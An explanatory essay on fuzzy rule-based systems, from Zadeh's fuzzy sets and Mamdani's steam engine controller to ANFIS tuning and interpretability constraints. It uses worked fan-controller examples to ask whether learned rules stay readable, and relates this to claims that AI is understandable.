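# What fuzzy systems research teaches about claims that AI is understandable

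## How a fuzzy rule turns words into a calculation

A fuzzy system is a computer program that follows if-then rules written in everyday words, such as "if the temperature is high, the fan is fast". The words have no exact boundaries, so a room can be partly warm and partly hot at once, and the program responds to both in proportion. Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, published the underlying mathematics in 1965, and since the 1970s engineers have used it to control steam engines, steelworks, trains and household appliances.

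The main appeal of fuzzy systems was that people could read them, since other methods can usually compute the same outputs. That stopped being reliably true once computers began to learn the rules from data, and researchers then spent some twenty years trying to restore and measure readability.

Researchers now make similar promises about much larger AI models. Some work on mechanistic interpretability, which means trying to explain a trained neural network through its internal parts and their interactions. Others build inherently interpretable models, whose working parts people can read without a separate explanation. Fuzzy rules are a good place to examine such promises because they are simple enough to work through by hand.

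### Degrees instead of yes or no

A thing either belongs to an ordinary set or doesn't. Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, observed that many of the classes people use have no such sharp boundary. Dogs are clearly animals and rocks clearly are not, but the status of starfish and bacteria is ambiguous. Zadeh proposed letting a thing belong to a set to a degree, which can be any number from 0 to 1. This is called a fuzzy set, and its membership function is the curve that gives the degree for each value of a variable.

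One of Zadeh's examples is the set of numbers "much greater than 1". The number 5 belongs to it to degree 0.01, 10 to degree 0.2, 100 to degree 0.95 and 500 to degree 1. Zadeh called the curve of these degrees precise but subjective. Once someone has drawn the curve, nothing vague is left in the calculation, but another person might have drawn the curve differently.

A degree of membership differs from a probability. In a room at 27 degrees, the temperature is known exactly, and the only open question is how well the word "hot" fits it. Zadeh therefore called the idea completely nonstatistical. Hagras, in *Towards Human Understandable Explainable AI*, offers a more practical reading. If seven out of ten people would call an income of $150,000 high, then its degree of membership in "high" is 0.7. This makes the degree something one could measure, but it also brings back the statistics that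 Zadeh had excluded.

A linguistic term is a word, such as "warm", that names a fuzzy set. Designers usually cover a variable with several terms, such as cool, warm and hot for temperature, and the fuzzy sets for these terms together form a fuzzy partition. *Interpretability of Linguistic Variables* (Bodenhofer and Bauer, 2005) uses a strict kind of partition in which the degrees at every point add up to 1. If a room's degree of "warm" falls, its combined degree of "cool" and "hot" must rise by the same amount.

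Rules often combine conditions, and Zadeh's 1965 paper gives simple arithmetic for this. "And" takes the smaller of two degrees, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the degree from 1. A room that is hot to degree 0.6 and humid to degree 0.3 is "hot and humid" to degree 0.3. Using the smaller degree for "and" is a convention, and the same paper also defines a product of two fuzzy sets, which would give 0.18.

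### Three rules for a fan

Take a fan whose speed depends on the temperature of a room. Temperature has three triangular fuzzy sets. Cool peaks at 15 degrees Celsius, warm at 22.5 and hot at 30, and each falls in a straight line to zero at its neighbour's peak. Below 15 degrees cool stays at 1, and above 30 degrees hot stays at 1. The rule base, which is the full list of rules, has three entries:

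- If the temperature is cool, the fan runs at 10 percent.
- If the temperature is warm, the fan runs at 40 percent.
- If the temperature is hot, the fan runs at 90 percent.

Now suppose the thermometer shows 27 degrees. That is 4.5 degrees past the peak of warm, out of the 7.5 degrees that separate it from the peak of hot. So the room is hot to degree 4.5 / 7.5 = 0.6, warm to degree 0.4, and not cool at all. The program weights the speed in each rule by the degree to which the rule's condition holds:

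0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 90 = 70 percent.

In general the program also divides by the sum of the degrees. Here that sum is always 1, so the division changes nothing.

| Temperature | Cool | Warm | Hot | Fan speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 30% |
| 22.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| 27 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 70% |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 35 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 90% |

Plotted over all temperatures, the result is a bent line. It is flat at 10 percent up to 15 degrees, climbs by 4 percentage points per degree until 22.5, climbs by about 6.7 points per degree until 30, and is flat again after that. An engineer could hand over that line as a graph or a formula and the fan would behave identically. What the rules add is a name for each corner of the line. (With ordinary sets, cut halfway between the peaks, the fan would jump from 40 to 90 percent as the room passed 26.25 degrees.)

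A fuzzy system whose rules conclude with a number or a formula is called a Takagi-Sugeno system, after the engineers Tomohiro Takagi and Michio Sugeno. The fan is the simplest case, because each of its rules concludes with a fixed number. A designer could instead write "if the temperature is hot, the fan speed is three times the temperature", and the hot rule's output at 27 degrees would be 81 percent. A formula gives the designer more freedom, but a reader has to do arithmetic to find the rule's output.

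### When the conclusion is also a word

A Mamdani system, named after the engineer Ebrahim Mamdani, uses rules with fuzzy sets in both the condition and the conclusion, such as "if the temperature is hot, the fan is fast". *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, by Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, describes such rules as the main early tool for building models in words. These rules are closer to how people talk but take more steps to compute.

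Suppose "medium" is a triangle over fan speeds that rises from 0 at 10 percent to 1 at 40 percent and falls back to 0 at 90 percent. "Fast" rises from 0 at 40 percent to 1 at 90 percent and stays at 1. At 27 degrees the condition "warm" holds to degree 0.4, so the program cuts off the top of "medium" at a height of 0.4. It cuts off "fast" at 0.6. Then it overlays the two shapes and keeps the higher value at each speed. The result is another fuzzy set over the range of fan speeds, but a motor needs a single speed, so a last step, defuzzification, reduces the set to one number.

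The designer can do that in several ways. The middle of the highest flat stretch, which here runs from 70 to 100 percent, is 85, while the centre of gravity of the whole hump is about 62. The Takagi-Sugeno version gave 70. So at the same temperature, three sets of rules that most readers would call the same produce 62, 70 or 85 percent, because of a choice that appears nowhere in the wording of the rules.

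Alonso and colleagues describe a fuzzy system as having two levels. The upper level holds the words and rules, and the lower level holds the curves and arithmetic. Only the lower level determines what the system does. They point out that, in principle, any word could be linked to any curve, as long as the same word always goes with the same curve. All the later claims for readable rules depend on the curves matching the words well.

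### From Zadeh's papers to a steam engine

*Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems* (Zadeh, 1973) addressed economies, organisations, medicine and other systems in which people play the main part. It proposed a "principle of incompatibility", which holds that as a system becomes more complex, precision and significance become almost mutually exclusive in statements about it. Zadeh argued that people cope because they think in labels for fuzzy sets and not in numbers. They summarise, keeping only as much precision as the task needs. Zadeh therefore proposed describing complicated systems with variables whose values are words, and with if-then statements that connect them. *The concept of a linguistic variable and its application to approximate reasoning-III* (Zadeh, 1975) again disputed the scientific tenet that understanding something well requires putting it into numbers.

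The first working test was nevertheless on a machine. At Queen Mary College in London, Mamdani and a doctoral student, S. Assilian, were trying to get a computer to learn to run a model steam engine. Gaines and Shaw (1985) recount the experiment in *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems*. Learning from scratch failed because the engine ran out of water before the computer had learned enough. To give it a head start, the two engineers wrote verbal instructions and used Zadeh's fuzzy sets to translate them into calculations. The instructions alone ran the engine very well, and further learning made the control worse. Mamdani and Assilian (1999), in *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller*, a reprint of their 1975 paper, call the result "far better than expected in its own right".

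Assilian's 1974 thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems*, gives the details. Every ten seconds the computer took in four numbers: how far the pressure and the speed were from their targets, and how fast each was changing. It then chose how much to change the heat and the throttle. Assilian played the part of the human operator and wrote eleven rules for the heater and eleven for the throttle, describing what a person at the controls would do. Small tables defined the words in the rules. For example, on a scale of pressure error from −6 to +6, "positive big" had degree 0.1 at +3, 0.4 at +4, 0.8 at +5 and 1 at +6.

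On the first attempt, the pressure rose nicely to its target but then drifted around it. The program logged which rules had contributed to each action, and Assilian used the log to find a rule that left the heat alone whenever the pressure was close to the target and changing slowly or not at all, so a slow drift away from the target went uncorrected. Assilian narrowed that rule, strengthened two others, added four more for the heater and deleted two throttle rules that had kept the speed from settling. The second version, with 24 rules, worked well enough that Assilian stopped there.

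Throughout, Assilian changed the rules but not the meanings of the words, because a new definition of "positive big" alters every rule that contains the phrase, and the engineer must recheck them all. Designers who later had computers make the changes mostly did not follow this practice.

Assilian judged the fuzzy controller comparable to a conventional digital controller, and industrial trials gave similar results. In *Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning* (1976), the proceedings of a workshop that Mamdani and Brian Gaines organised, two British Steel researchers, Carter and Hague, report on a plant that prepares iron ore for the blast furnace. The aim was to keep the ore mixture evenly permeable to air. Compared with manual operation, fuzzy control reduced the variation in permeability by 40 percent in one trial and 23 percent in another, before any adjustment at the plant. The conventional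 controller reduced it by 33 percent in a similar trial, and usually by between 20 and 40 percent. The readable controller therefore performed about as well as the conventional one and, according to Hague, cost more, so the case for it had to rest on something besides performance.

Part of that case came up at the same workshop. A participant named Hammond worried that no theory showed that a fuzzy controller would remain stable. Mamdani replied that runaway instability could not arise because the rules were common sense, and that engineers could fix milder oscillations by adjusting the rules. This is an early version of a recurring argument in the subject, that a machine will behave sensibly because people can see that its rules are sensible. But Assilian's first 22 rules were also common sense, and they did not keep the pressure steady.

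Commercial success followed, most visibly in Japan. The city of Sendai began running its trains with a fuzzy controller in 1987, and manufacturers built the method into cameras and washing machines. Bodenhofer and Bauer say the triumph of fuzzy systems began with these consumer goods, and they list the usual explanations for it: engineers can build and maintain a system quickly when its settings are rules in words, automate a job for which they have only a verbal description, and learn about an existing controller by restating it as rules. These are all benefits to engineers. People who bought washing machines didn't read the rules inside them, so sales are weak evidence that anyone other than engineers could understand the rules.

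### Why an expert's own rules are easy to understand

People wrote down practical knowledge as loose rules long before fuzzy systems existed. Gaines and Shaw quote a training manual that instructs lime kiln operators to reduce the fuel when the burning zone is drastically cold and to increase it when the zone is only slightly cold. The manual was useful even though nobody defined "drastically" for the operators. Hagras gives a similar example from driving. People tell each other to slow down when the car ahead is close and the road is slightly slippery, though they would struggle to put numbers on any of it.

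When the expert who gives such advice also writes the rule base, the result has a good chance of being understandable. Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, gives two reasons. First, the expert chooses words to express something already in mind and says roughly where "high" begins. Second, the models tend to be small, with only a few inputs, because nobody can write hundreds of rules by hand and keep track of them all. Hüllermeier calls this expert the producer of the model. Someone who receives a model that a computer has fitted to data is only its consumer, and neither reason applies.

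In Hüllermeier's example, a textile expert uses eight rules to describe how strongly a dye colours polyester, depending on the dye's concentration, the temperature and the time. One of them is "If temp is high and conc is low, then K/S is medium", where K/S measures the depth of colour. Each rule is easy to follow, but a quick reading misses flaws in the list. One rule predicts a high K/S for medium temperature and high concentration, whatever the time, while another predicts a medium K/S for the same conditions when the time is low. No rule covers medium temperature with low concentration. The fuzzy arithmetic blends the two conflicting answers, which is convenient for the dyer, but the program gives no warning that the rules conflict.

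The rules also reflect the expert's thinking only up to a point. The expert supplies the words and perhaps the peaks of the curves, but few experts have an opinion on whether "and" should mean the minimum or the product, or on how to turn the output curve into a number. In the fan example, those choices moved the result from 62 to 85 percent.

Alonso and colleagues list four benefits of being able to read a model. The first is integration, which means that experts can compare the model's contents with their own knowledge and combine the two. The second is interaction, which means that users can change the model directly by adding a rule or redrawing the curve behind a word. The third is validation, which means checking the rules against common sense and knowledge of the field to find mistakes. The fourth is trust, which they consider the most important. A system that can explain how it reached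 its output can convince users that it is reliable, and this matters most where a human expert bears the responsibility, as in medical diagnosis.

Assilian's thesis contains a good example of validation. Assilian trained two conventional learning programs to imitate the fuzzy controller, and they disagreed with it on only about 16 percent of heating decisions. But they did not reproduce its sensible policy of easing off the heat when the pressure was just below target and rising fast. They added heat instead, which would make the pressure overshoot. Assilian could spot this because a person could state the policy in words and look for it.

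Trust differs from the other three benefits because a clear explanation can convince people whether or not it is correct. Integration, interaction and validation fail visibly if the words do not match what the system does. For example, an expert edits a rule and the system then does the wrong thing.

### Three claims inside one word

Calling a model "understandable" can mean that a person can read its description. It can also mean that what the person takes from the description is true of the model, or that reading it helps them do something, such as predict the next output, find a fault or decide whether to overrule the machine. People in the field often shifted between these claims, though evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

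Alonso and colleagues distinguish readability from comprehensibility. Readability is how easy a description is to take in, which depends mostly on its size because human short-term memory is small. A description is comprehensible if the reader's understanding of it matches what the model does. This requires the fuzzy set behind each word to agree with the reader's concept of that word. Alonso and colleagues call this agreement cointension, a term they take from Zadeh.

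The fan example shows that a rule base can be readable without being comprehensible. If we swap the labels "cool" and "hot" but leave the curves alone, the fan still runs at 70 percent at 27 degrees. The rule base still has three short lines, so it is just as readable as before. But one of those lines is now "if the temperature is cool, the fan runs at 90 percent", and everyone who reads it will be wrong about what the fan does. Conversely, three hundred rules with perfectly chosen words would be comprehensible one at a time but unreadable as a whole.

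A description can also be true without being useful. Bodenhofer and Bauer set a demanding standard by requiring that a person be able to estimate the system's behaviour from the rule base alone. From the three fan rules alone, a reader can tell that the fan speeds up as the room warms, and that at 27 degrees it should run at between 40 and 90 percent. To calculate the actual speed of 70 percent, the reader also needs the curves and the weighting. Whether that range is precise enough depends on what the reader is trying to do.

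The steam engine provides the best early evidence on this last claim, and the evidence is mixed. Assilian had written every rule and knew exactly what each word meant, but did not foresee that the pressure would wander. The fault became apparent only after the engine had run and the log showed which rules were active at each moment. Assilian thought a human operator would probably have had great difficulty correcting the rules without that log.

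## How learning from data made rules harder to read

Assilian needed one round of corrections to get two dozen rules working, but larger systems were harder to get working. The designer has to choose the rules, the curves behind the words, the arithmetic for "and" and the method of defuzzification. Hüllermeier notes that these parts interact in such complicated ways that it is hard to know which one to change when the output is wrong. Experts may also struggle to put what they know into rules, a problem that AI researchers call the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

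By about 1990 engineers could instead use a computer to search for curves and rules that reproduced measurements of the process they wanted to model. They often had such measurements. Some jobs required this method because new measurements arrived all the time, and no expert could keep updating the model by hand.

The method of learning came from neural networks. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains them, calculates how a model's error would change if each of its adjustable numbers changed slightly. Jang and Sun (1995), in *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control*, explain that this works for any model whose output varies smoothly with those numbers, including fuzzy systems. They thought fuzzy systems had an advantage over neural networks because they could start from an expert's rules and then improve them using data. But Alonso and colleagues, in their history of the field, write that researchers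 in the 1990s pursued accuracy and ended up with extremely complicated rules.

### Training a fuzzy system like a neural network

The standard method is ANFIS, short for adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system, which Jyh-Shing Roger Jang published in 1993. Jang arranged the calculation of a Takagi-Sugeno system in five layers:

1. The first layer computes the degree to which each input belongs to each fuzzy set. A common choice of curve is the bell 1 / (1 + |(x − c) / a|^(2b)), where the adjustable numbers c, a and b set the centre, the width and the steepness of the sides.
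2. The second layer multiplies the degrees in each rule's condition, which gives the strength of the rule.
3. The third layer divides each rule's strength by the sum of all the strengths, so that the shares add up to 1.
4. The fourth layer multiplies each share by the rule's conclusion. With two inputs x and y, the conclusion is a formula of the form p·x + q·y + r.
5. The fifth layer adds up the results.

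The fan from the previous section has only one input, so the second layer has nothing to multiply. The strengths already add up to 1, so the third layer changes nothing. The fourth and fifth layers do the weighting that gave 70 percent at 27 degrees.

Training requires examples of inputs paired with the right output, and it alternates between two steps. First the program keeps the fuzzy sets fixed and adjusts the rules' conclusions. The output is then a weighted sum of the numbers in the conclusions, so the program can calculate their best values all at once by least squares, the usual method for fitting a line to points. Next it keeps the conclusions fixed and works backwards through the layers to find how the error would change if each fuzzy set's curve were a little wider, steeper or further along the scale. It adjusts every curve slightly in the direction that reduces the error, a method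 called gradient descent. The program repeats these two steps, often for hundreds of rounds.

The error is the sum, over all the examples, of (right output − computed output)². Training reduces only this sum, and no term in it depends on whether the curve called "warm" still covers temperatures that a person would call warm.

Judged by prediction error, the method worked very well. Jang and Sun trained ANFIS to predict a chaotic series of numbers six steps ahead from four earlier values. With two fuzzy sets for each input, the model had 16 rules and 104 adjustable numbers, of which 24 shaped the sets' curves and 80 were coefficients in the rules' conclusions. After about 500 rounds of training on 500 examples, its typical error on 500 new ones was 0.7 percent of the series' standard deviation. The error was 2 percent for an ordinary neural network with about 540 adjustable numbers and 4 percent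 for a sixth-order polynomial. Jang and Sun compared the methods only by error. To learn something about the series from the fuzzy model, a reader would have to study 16 formulas with five coefficients each.

Engineers can still get ANFIS as ready-made software. MathWorks' documentation page *Neuro-Adaptive Learning and ANFIS* describes keeping a second set of data to detect overfitting, which happens when a model learns the quirks of its training examples. This is a sensible precaution, but it too compares only outputs.

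### Words that drift

Assilian changed the rules and left the meanings of their words alone, whereas ANFIS keeps the wording of the rules and changes the curves that define those words.

Suppose an engineer tunes the fan on readings from a room that stayed very close to 27 degrees, where a person kept the fan at about 70 percent. Tuning leaves cool and hot where they were. It turns warm into a triangle from 20 to 42 degrees with its peak at 31, and it sets the fan to 85 percent for warm and 52 percent for hot. At 27 degrees, warm is now 7 / 11 = 0.636 and hot is still 0.6. These add up to more than 1, so this time the division matters:

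(0.636 × 85 + 0.6 × 52) / (0.636 + 0.6) = 69 percent.

The output at 27 degrees has barely changed and still fits the training data. But "warm" now peaks at 31 degrees, although a room is already fully "hot" at 30. Anyone who reads the rules will conclude that the fan should slow down when the room gets hot.

| Temperature | Original fan | Tuned fan |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 10% |
| 22.5 | 40% | 85% |
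| 25 | 57% | 71% |
| 27 | 70% | 69% |
| 30 | 90% | 68% |
| 35 | 90% | 65% |

The tuned fan behaves badly at temperatures away from 27 degrees, and it does slow down in the heat. The strange rules are a useful warning here because they reveal a fault that the training error does not. Alonso and colleagues count this kind of validation among the benefits of readable models. It works only if someone reads the rules after training and can tell a faulty system from a badly worded one.

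The example is extreme. Tuning often changes the curves only slightly if they start out sensible and the data cover the whole range. But Hüllermeier points out that a dataset is a random sample, so a few outliers can shift a fuzzy partition considerably. Two engineers who tune the same rules on different samples may get different meanings for "warm", neither of which necessarily matches what people mean by a warm room.

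### One word per rule

A radial basis function network is a neural network in which each internal unit has a centre and responds most strongly to inputs near that centre. The response is often exp(−d² / σ²), where d is the distance from the centre and σ sets the width. In one common version, each unit also has an output value, and the network's output is the average of these values, weighted by the responses.

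The fan works in almost exactly this way. If we replace its triangles with these bell-shaped curves, centred at 15, 22.5 and 30 degrees, the fan is a network with three units whose output values are 10, 40 and 90. The match also holds for two inputs if "and" means multiplication. Multiplying exp(−d₁² / σ²) by exp(−d₂² / σ²) gives exp(−(d₁² + d₂²) / σ²), and by Pythagoras's theorem d₁² + d₂² is the squared distance from the centre. Jang and Sun therefore call these networks functionally equivalent, under minor conditions, to the simplest Takagi-Sugeno systems.

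This type of neural network does the same calculation as a fuzzy model. The contrast that fuzzy researchers liked to draw between their readable models and "black-box" networks therefore has to rest, in this case, on the words used to label the curves and on whether those words describe the curves accurately.

In the fan's rule base, and in Assilian's, all the rules draw on the same few sets, so a reader can rely on "hot" meaning the same thing wherever it appears. In the network, by contrast, each unit has its own centre. Many methods for learning fuzzy rules likewise give each rule its own sets. The program sorts the data into clusters of similar points, makes one rule for each cluster, and projects the cluster onto each input to get the rule's fuzzy sets.

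For a fan that responds to humidity as well as temperature, the program might find four clusters, with temperature centres at 24, 26, 26.5 and 29 degrees. A reader might accept "warm" for the set around 24 and "hot" for the set around 29. But no everyday word fits 26 degrees without also fitting 26.5, and thirty clusters would produce thirty temperature sets. A diagram in *Heuristic design of fuzzy inference systems* (Ojha, Abraham and Snášel, 2019) contrasts a regular grid, formed by two sets for each input, with three clusters that each have their own set on each input.

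Engineers accepted the extra sets because they improved accuracy. *FRULER* (Rodríguez-Fdez, Mucientes and Bugarín, 2015) calls a rule base "linguistic" if its rules share the same sets and "approximative" if each rule has its own. It reports that linguistic rule bases are easier to understand, but approximative ones usually make smaller errors.

### Conclusions in algebra

Ojha and colleagues say that, of the two main types of fuzzy system, Mamdani systems have rules that are easier to interpret and Takagi-Sugeno systems fit data better. The formulas in Takagi-Sugeno rules have many coefficients, which least squares can adjust quickly.

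A formula is easy to misread, even though it seems more exact than a word. Suppose we change only the hot rule in the original fan, so that its conclusion is three times the temperature. At 27 degrees, the fan then speeds up by about 7.3 percentage points for each extra degree, rather than the 3 a reader might expect, because a rise in temperature also shifts the balance from the warm rule to the hot one. The discrepancy is even plainer in the version with fixed numbers, where the fan speeds up as the room gets warmer although no conclusion includes the temperature.

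Rodríguez-Fdez and colleagues defend the use of formulas in rules. They grant that such rules are further from natural language, but argue that a weighted sum shows directly how each input affects the output. They also argue that people in fields such as robotics and medical imaging may prefer this. Their learning method penalises large coefficients and sets some coefficients to zero, which shortens the formulas.

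In Jang and Sun's example of a controller that balances poles of different lengths, each rule's condition refers only to the pole's length, and each conclusion is the formula for an ordinary linear controller that an engineer has designed for that length. A control engineer can check every rule separately because someone designed each formula for its own range of inputs. When a program instead fits all the formulas together, it looks for the smallest total error, so a formula may be wrong within its own range if neighbouring formulas offset the error.

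### No rule acts alone

Fixed numbers don't prevent this kind of compensation. Hüllermeier mentions that fuzzy models often give each rule a weight that multiplies the rule's strength. We could change the original fan in three ways. Hot would rise in a straight line from 0 at 15 degrees to 1 at 30, so that it overlaps with all of warm. The warm rule would have a weight of 0.5, and its conclusion would change from 40 percent to minus 10 percent.

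At 22.5 degrees, warm is 1 and counts for 0.5 after weighting, while hot is now 0.5. The fan runs at 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 90 = 40 percent. At 27 degrees it runs at 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 90 = 70 percent. Both speeds are the same as before. The two fans also run at the same speed at every other temperature, so nobody could tell them apart from data, however much they collected. Yet one of the rules is now "if the temperature is warm, the fan runs at minus 10 percent", which no fan can do. The rule makes sense only as a correction to the hot rule, which is active at temperatures where 90 percent is far too much.

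The tuned fan's odd rules accompanied a real fault, but this fan also has odd rules and works perfectly. A reader therefore can't tell from odd rules alone whether a fan is faulty. To find out, the reader has to calculate its outputs, and then reading the rules has saved no work.

How the program combines the rules can also change their meaning. Jang and Sun note that some engineers save time by leaving out the division by the sum of the strengths. They warn that the sets may then lose their linguistic meaning unless the strengths add up to nearly 1. In the tuned fan, the strengths add up to 1.236 at 27 degrees, so without the division the fan would run at 85 percent instead of 69, even though the rules and curves are the same.

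### Too many rules to read

The fan has one input and three terms, so three rules cover every case. If every combination of terms gets its own rule, four inputs with three terms each need 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rules, and ten inputs need 59,049. At ten seconds a rule, reading all 59,049 would take nearly a week without a break. Even with only two terms per input, ten inputs need 1,024 rules, a number that Jang and Sun call prohibitively large.

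Such a model is also hard to learn from data. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to the ANFIS software, advises having at least as many training examples as adjustable numbers. With ten inputs, each Takagi-Sugeno conclusion has eleven coefficients, so 59,049 rules would need about 650,000 examples.

Experts avoid this growth by writing rules that leave out some of the inputs, as the textile expert did, and by working on small problems. Programs that learn from data can limit it in other ways, but these tend to make the rules less meaningful. Clustering keeps the number of rules down but gives each rule its own sets. Another method divides the inputs step by step, like a decision tree, and makes rules only for the resulting regions. Jang and Sun say that this reduces the growth but requires more sets for each input, and that these sets usually lack clear meanings such as "small" or "big".

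Hüllermeier blames the flat structure of rule bases. Each rule covers a small region of the possible inputs, and no rule can use another's result. Deep neural networks handle many inputs partly because they work in stages, and fuzzy systems can too. If an output depends on x, y and z, one rule base might combine y and z into an intermediate result, and a second might combine that result with x. For ten inputs with three terms each, a chain of nine such rule bases, with nine rules each, would need only 81 rules if the problem can be broken up this way.

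A reader can follow the chain of rules in a layered system only if the intermediate results have names. A designer might call one of them "discomfort" because it combines temperature and humidity, but there may be no word for a result that a program creates to reduce the error. Hüllermeier says that few people use layered systems in practice, that they are hard to design, and that they could make interpretability worse.

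### Hüllermeier's "myth of interpretability"

Hüllermeier argued in a 2017 paper that fuzzy researchers kept claiming that their models were interpretable after giving up the way of working that had justified the claim. In his view, data-driven fuzzy models are "not at all more interpretable than any other type of model", and often less so.

The argument rests mainly on people changing from producers of the model to consumers of it. When a program fits the rules, people have to work out what the words mean from curves they did not draw. Using the same name for an expert's rules and a program's rules hides this difference.

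Hüllermeier also asks how to show such a model to its users. The technical detail may overwhelm them if they see the membership functions. Showing them only the words requires someone to find words that fit the curves and that different users understand in the same way, and the learning method doesn't supply those. It is also unclear why a learned model should be fuzzy at all. An expert's "high" is vague because the expert thinks in vague terms, but measurements are usually precise, and Hüllermeier finds the vagueness that a program extracts from them "at best suspicious".

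Hüllermeier acknowledges that size is a problem for other models as well as fuzzy systems. An accurate decision tree may have hundreds of nodes, even though researchers often praise decision trees as easy to interpret. Hüllermeier rejects the assumption that a model is understandable just because it consists of rules.

The paper gives good reasons to doubt that assumption, but it reports no tests with readers. Hüllermeier says that claims that fuzzy models are interpretable lack scientific support, partly because interpretability is hard to measure objectively. The same difficulty applies to the claim that they are often less interpretable than other models. Hüllermeier also recommends, and helped develop, an alternative called the fuzzy pattern tree, which combines fuzzy conditions step by step in a hierarchy. These limitations don't affect the problems of drifting words and compensating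 rules, which anyone can check with a calculator.

### What the defenders answered

One answer is that careless learning methods make rules harder to read and that better methods can avoid this. Alonso and colleagues report that some researchers were already saying in the 1990s that fuzzy models are not interpretable in themselves and that interpretability depends on careful design. This concedes much of Hüllermeier's case, because a model cannot then be called interpretable just because it is fuzzy.

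The method of Rodríguez-Fdez and colleagues is an example of such design. For each input, all the rules share one fuzzy partition, in which the membership degrees always add up to 1. The program builds each partition by adding one set at a time and adjusting only the new set's neighbours, and it is designed to keep the number of sets and rules small. On 28 real-world datasets, the researchers found their models simpler and more accurate than those of three other methods, even though some of those models gave each rule its own sets.

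With a partition of this kind, warm could not have moved past hot. The program still chooses where to divide an input, based on which point lets straight lines best fit the data on both sides. If that point is 19 degrees, the sets are in a sensible order, but a reader who thinks of 19 degrees as plainly cool will misjudge what the rules do there.

The other answer is to have an expert write the rules and use data only to adjust the numbers in them. Hüllermeier also describes this approach and says it worked for the dyeing problem. The expert's rules narrow the search, so the program learns faster and is less likely to overfit, which helps most when data are scarce. But if the expert is wrong, the rules can keep the program from finding the best model, and with plenty of data a purely data-driven model is often more accurate. Jang and Sun say it is common practice to divide the work in a similar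 way, with engineers using their knowledge to choose the inputs, the number of sets and the number of rules, and using data to set the rest.

Yet the fan was tuned this way too. A person chose the three words and the three rules, and the program adjusted only numbers. The expert's wording stayed the same, but "warm" came to mean something hotter than "hot". Calibration keeps the expert's meaning only if the designer limits how far each curve can move and how much each conclusion can change, even where a larger change would fit the data better.

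## Rules that keep words tied to their meaning

In the late 1990s researchers began to write down such limits. De Oliveira's *Semantic constraints for membership function optimization* (1999) addresses the loss of meaning that tuning can cause. A companion paper, *Towards neuro-linguistic modeling* (1999), lists properties that a curve needs for a word to describe it and turns them into constraints on tuning.

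Others added to the list. *Interpretability constraints for fuzzy information granulation* (Mencar and Fanelli, 2008) surveyed the proposed constraints and found no agreement on which ones to adopt, because interpretability is subjective. Alonso and colleagues sort the best-known constraints by level, from single fuzzy sets to the whole rule base.

### Single sets

A fuzzy set is normal if at least one value belongs to it fully. If membership in "hot" never rose above 0.7, no room would be clearly hot, though anyone reading the rules would assume that some rooms are.

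A fuzzy set is convex if the membership degree of any point between two others is at least as high as the lower of theirs. A "warm" set that peaks at 20° and 28° but dips at 24° is not convex. People who learn that 20° and 28° both count as warm will assume that 24° does too.

Continuity means the curve has no jumps. Alonso and colleagues justify it by how people perceive things. A room cools gradually, so readers expect the word "warm" to apply less and less as it cools.

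The badly tuned fan from the previous section passes all these tests because its "warm" is a well-formed triangle. The only problem is that triangle's position relative to "hot".

### Sets that share a variable

A variable should have few terms, because people have to remember them. Alonso and colleagues cite psychological studies for keeping to nine or fewer, and say that three to five is usually convenient. This limit can reduce accuracy, because a model with more terms can follow the data more closely.

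Different words also need clearly different sets, a property called distinguishability. Without it, a reader takes "warm" and "hot" for two situations when the program treats them almost as one. Coverage is the requirement that every value belong to at least one set to a reasonable degree, often 0.5. The tuned fan fails on both counts:

| Temperature | Cool | Warm | Hot | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
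| 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 22.5 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 27 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| 31 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 35 | 0 | 0.64 | 1 | 1.64 |

At 31 degrees the room counts as fully warm and fully hot. At 22.5 degrees its membership in "warm" is only 0.23 and its membership in every other category is zero, yet the fan runs at 85 percent, the same speed as when the warm rule applies fully and alone. This happens because the calculation divides by the sum of the rule strengths, so a rule that barely applies completely determines the fan speed when no other rule is active.

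Distinguishability conflicts with coverage, because widening the sets to close the gaps between them also makes them overlap more and so harder to tell apart. The usual compromise is to have neighbouring sets cross at a membership of 0.5, as they do in the original fan at 18.75 and 26.25 degrees.

The sets should also follow the order of the words. Bell-shaped curves, popular because gradient descent needs smooth functions, can subtly break this condition. Pota and Esposito, in *Insights into Interpretability of Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, point out that if the lower of two such sets is wider, its curve is again above the higher set's at large values. Suppose both sets use the curve exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance from the centre, with "warm" centred at 22 degrees (σ = 5) and "hot" at 28 (σ = 2). At 36 degrees the room is warm to degree 0.02 and hot to degree 0.0003. Both degrees are tiny,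 but the division scales them up. With only these two rules and their original speeds of 40 and 90 percent, the fan would slow from 74 percent at 28 degrees to 41 percent at 36.

### The rule base as a whole

Alonso and colleagues recommend using few rules and keeping them short. A short rule is easier to read and applies more generally. But a rule that leaves out an input overlaps with more of the other rules, so it is more likely to contradict one of them, as happened in the textile expert's list. Rules are consistent if they don't reach conflicting conclusions under the same conditions.

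A rule base is complete if every possible input activates at least one rule strongly enough, again often to degree 0.5. Good coverage of each variable does not guarantee this, even with a rule for every combination of terms. Suppose a room is halfway between warm and hot and halfway between dry and humid, with all four degrees at 0.5. The rules for this room have strength 0.5 if "and" takes the smaller degree, but only 0.25 if it multiplies the degrees. With ten inputs, multiplication could reduce the strength to 0.001. Conversely, if every input activates some rule, then every value must belong to some set, as Alonso Moral, Castiello, Magdalena and colleagues (2021) note in *Interpretability Constraints and Criteria for Fuzzy Systems*.

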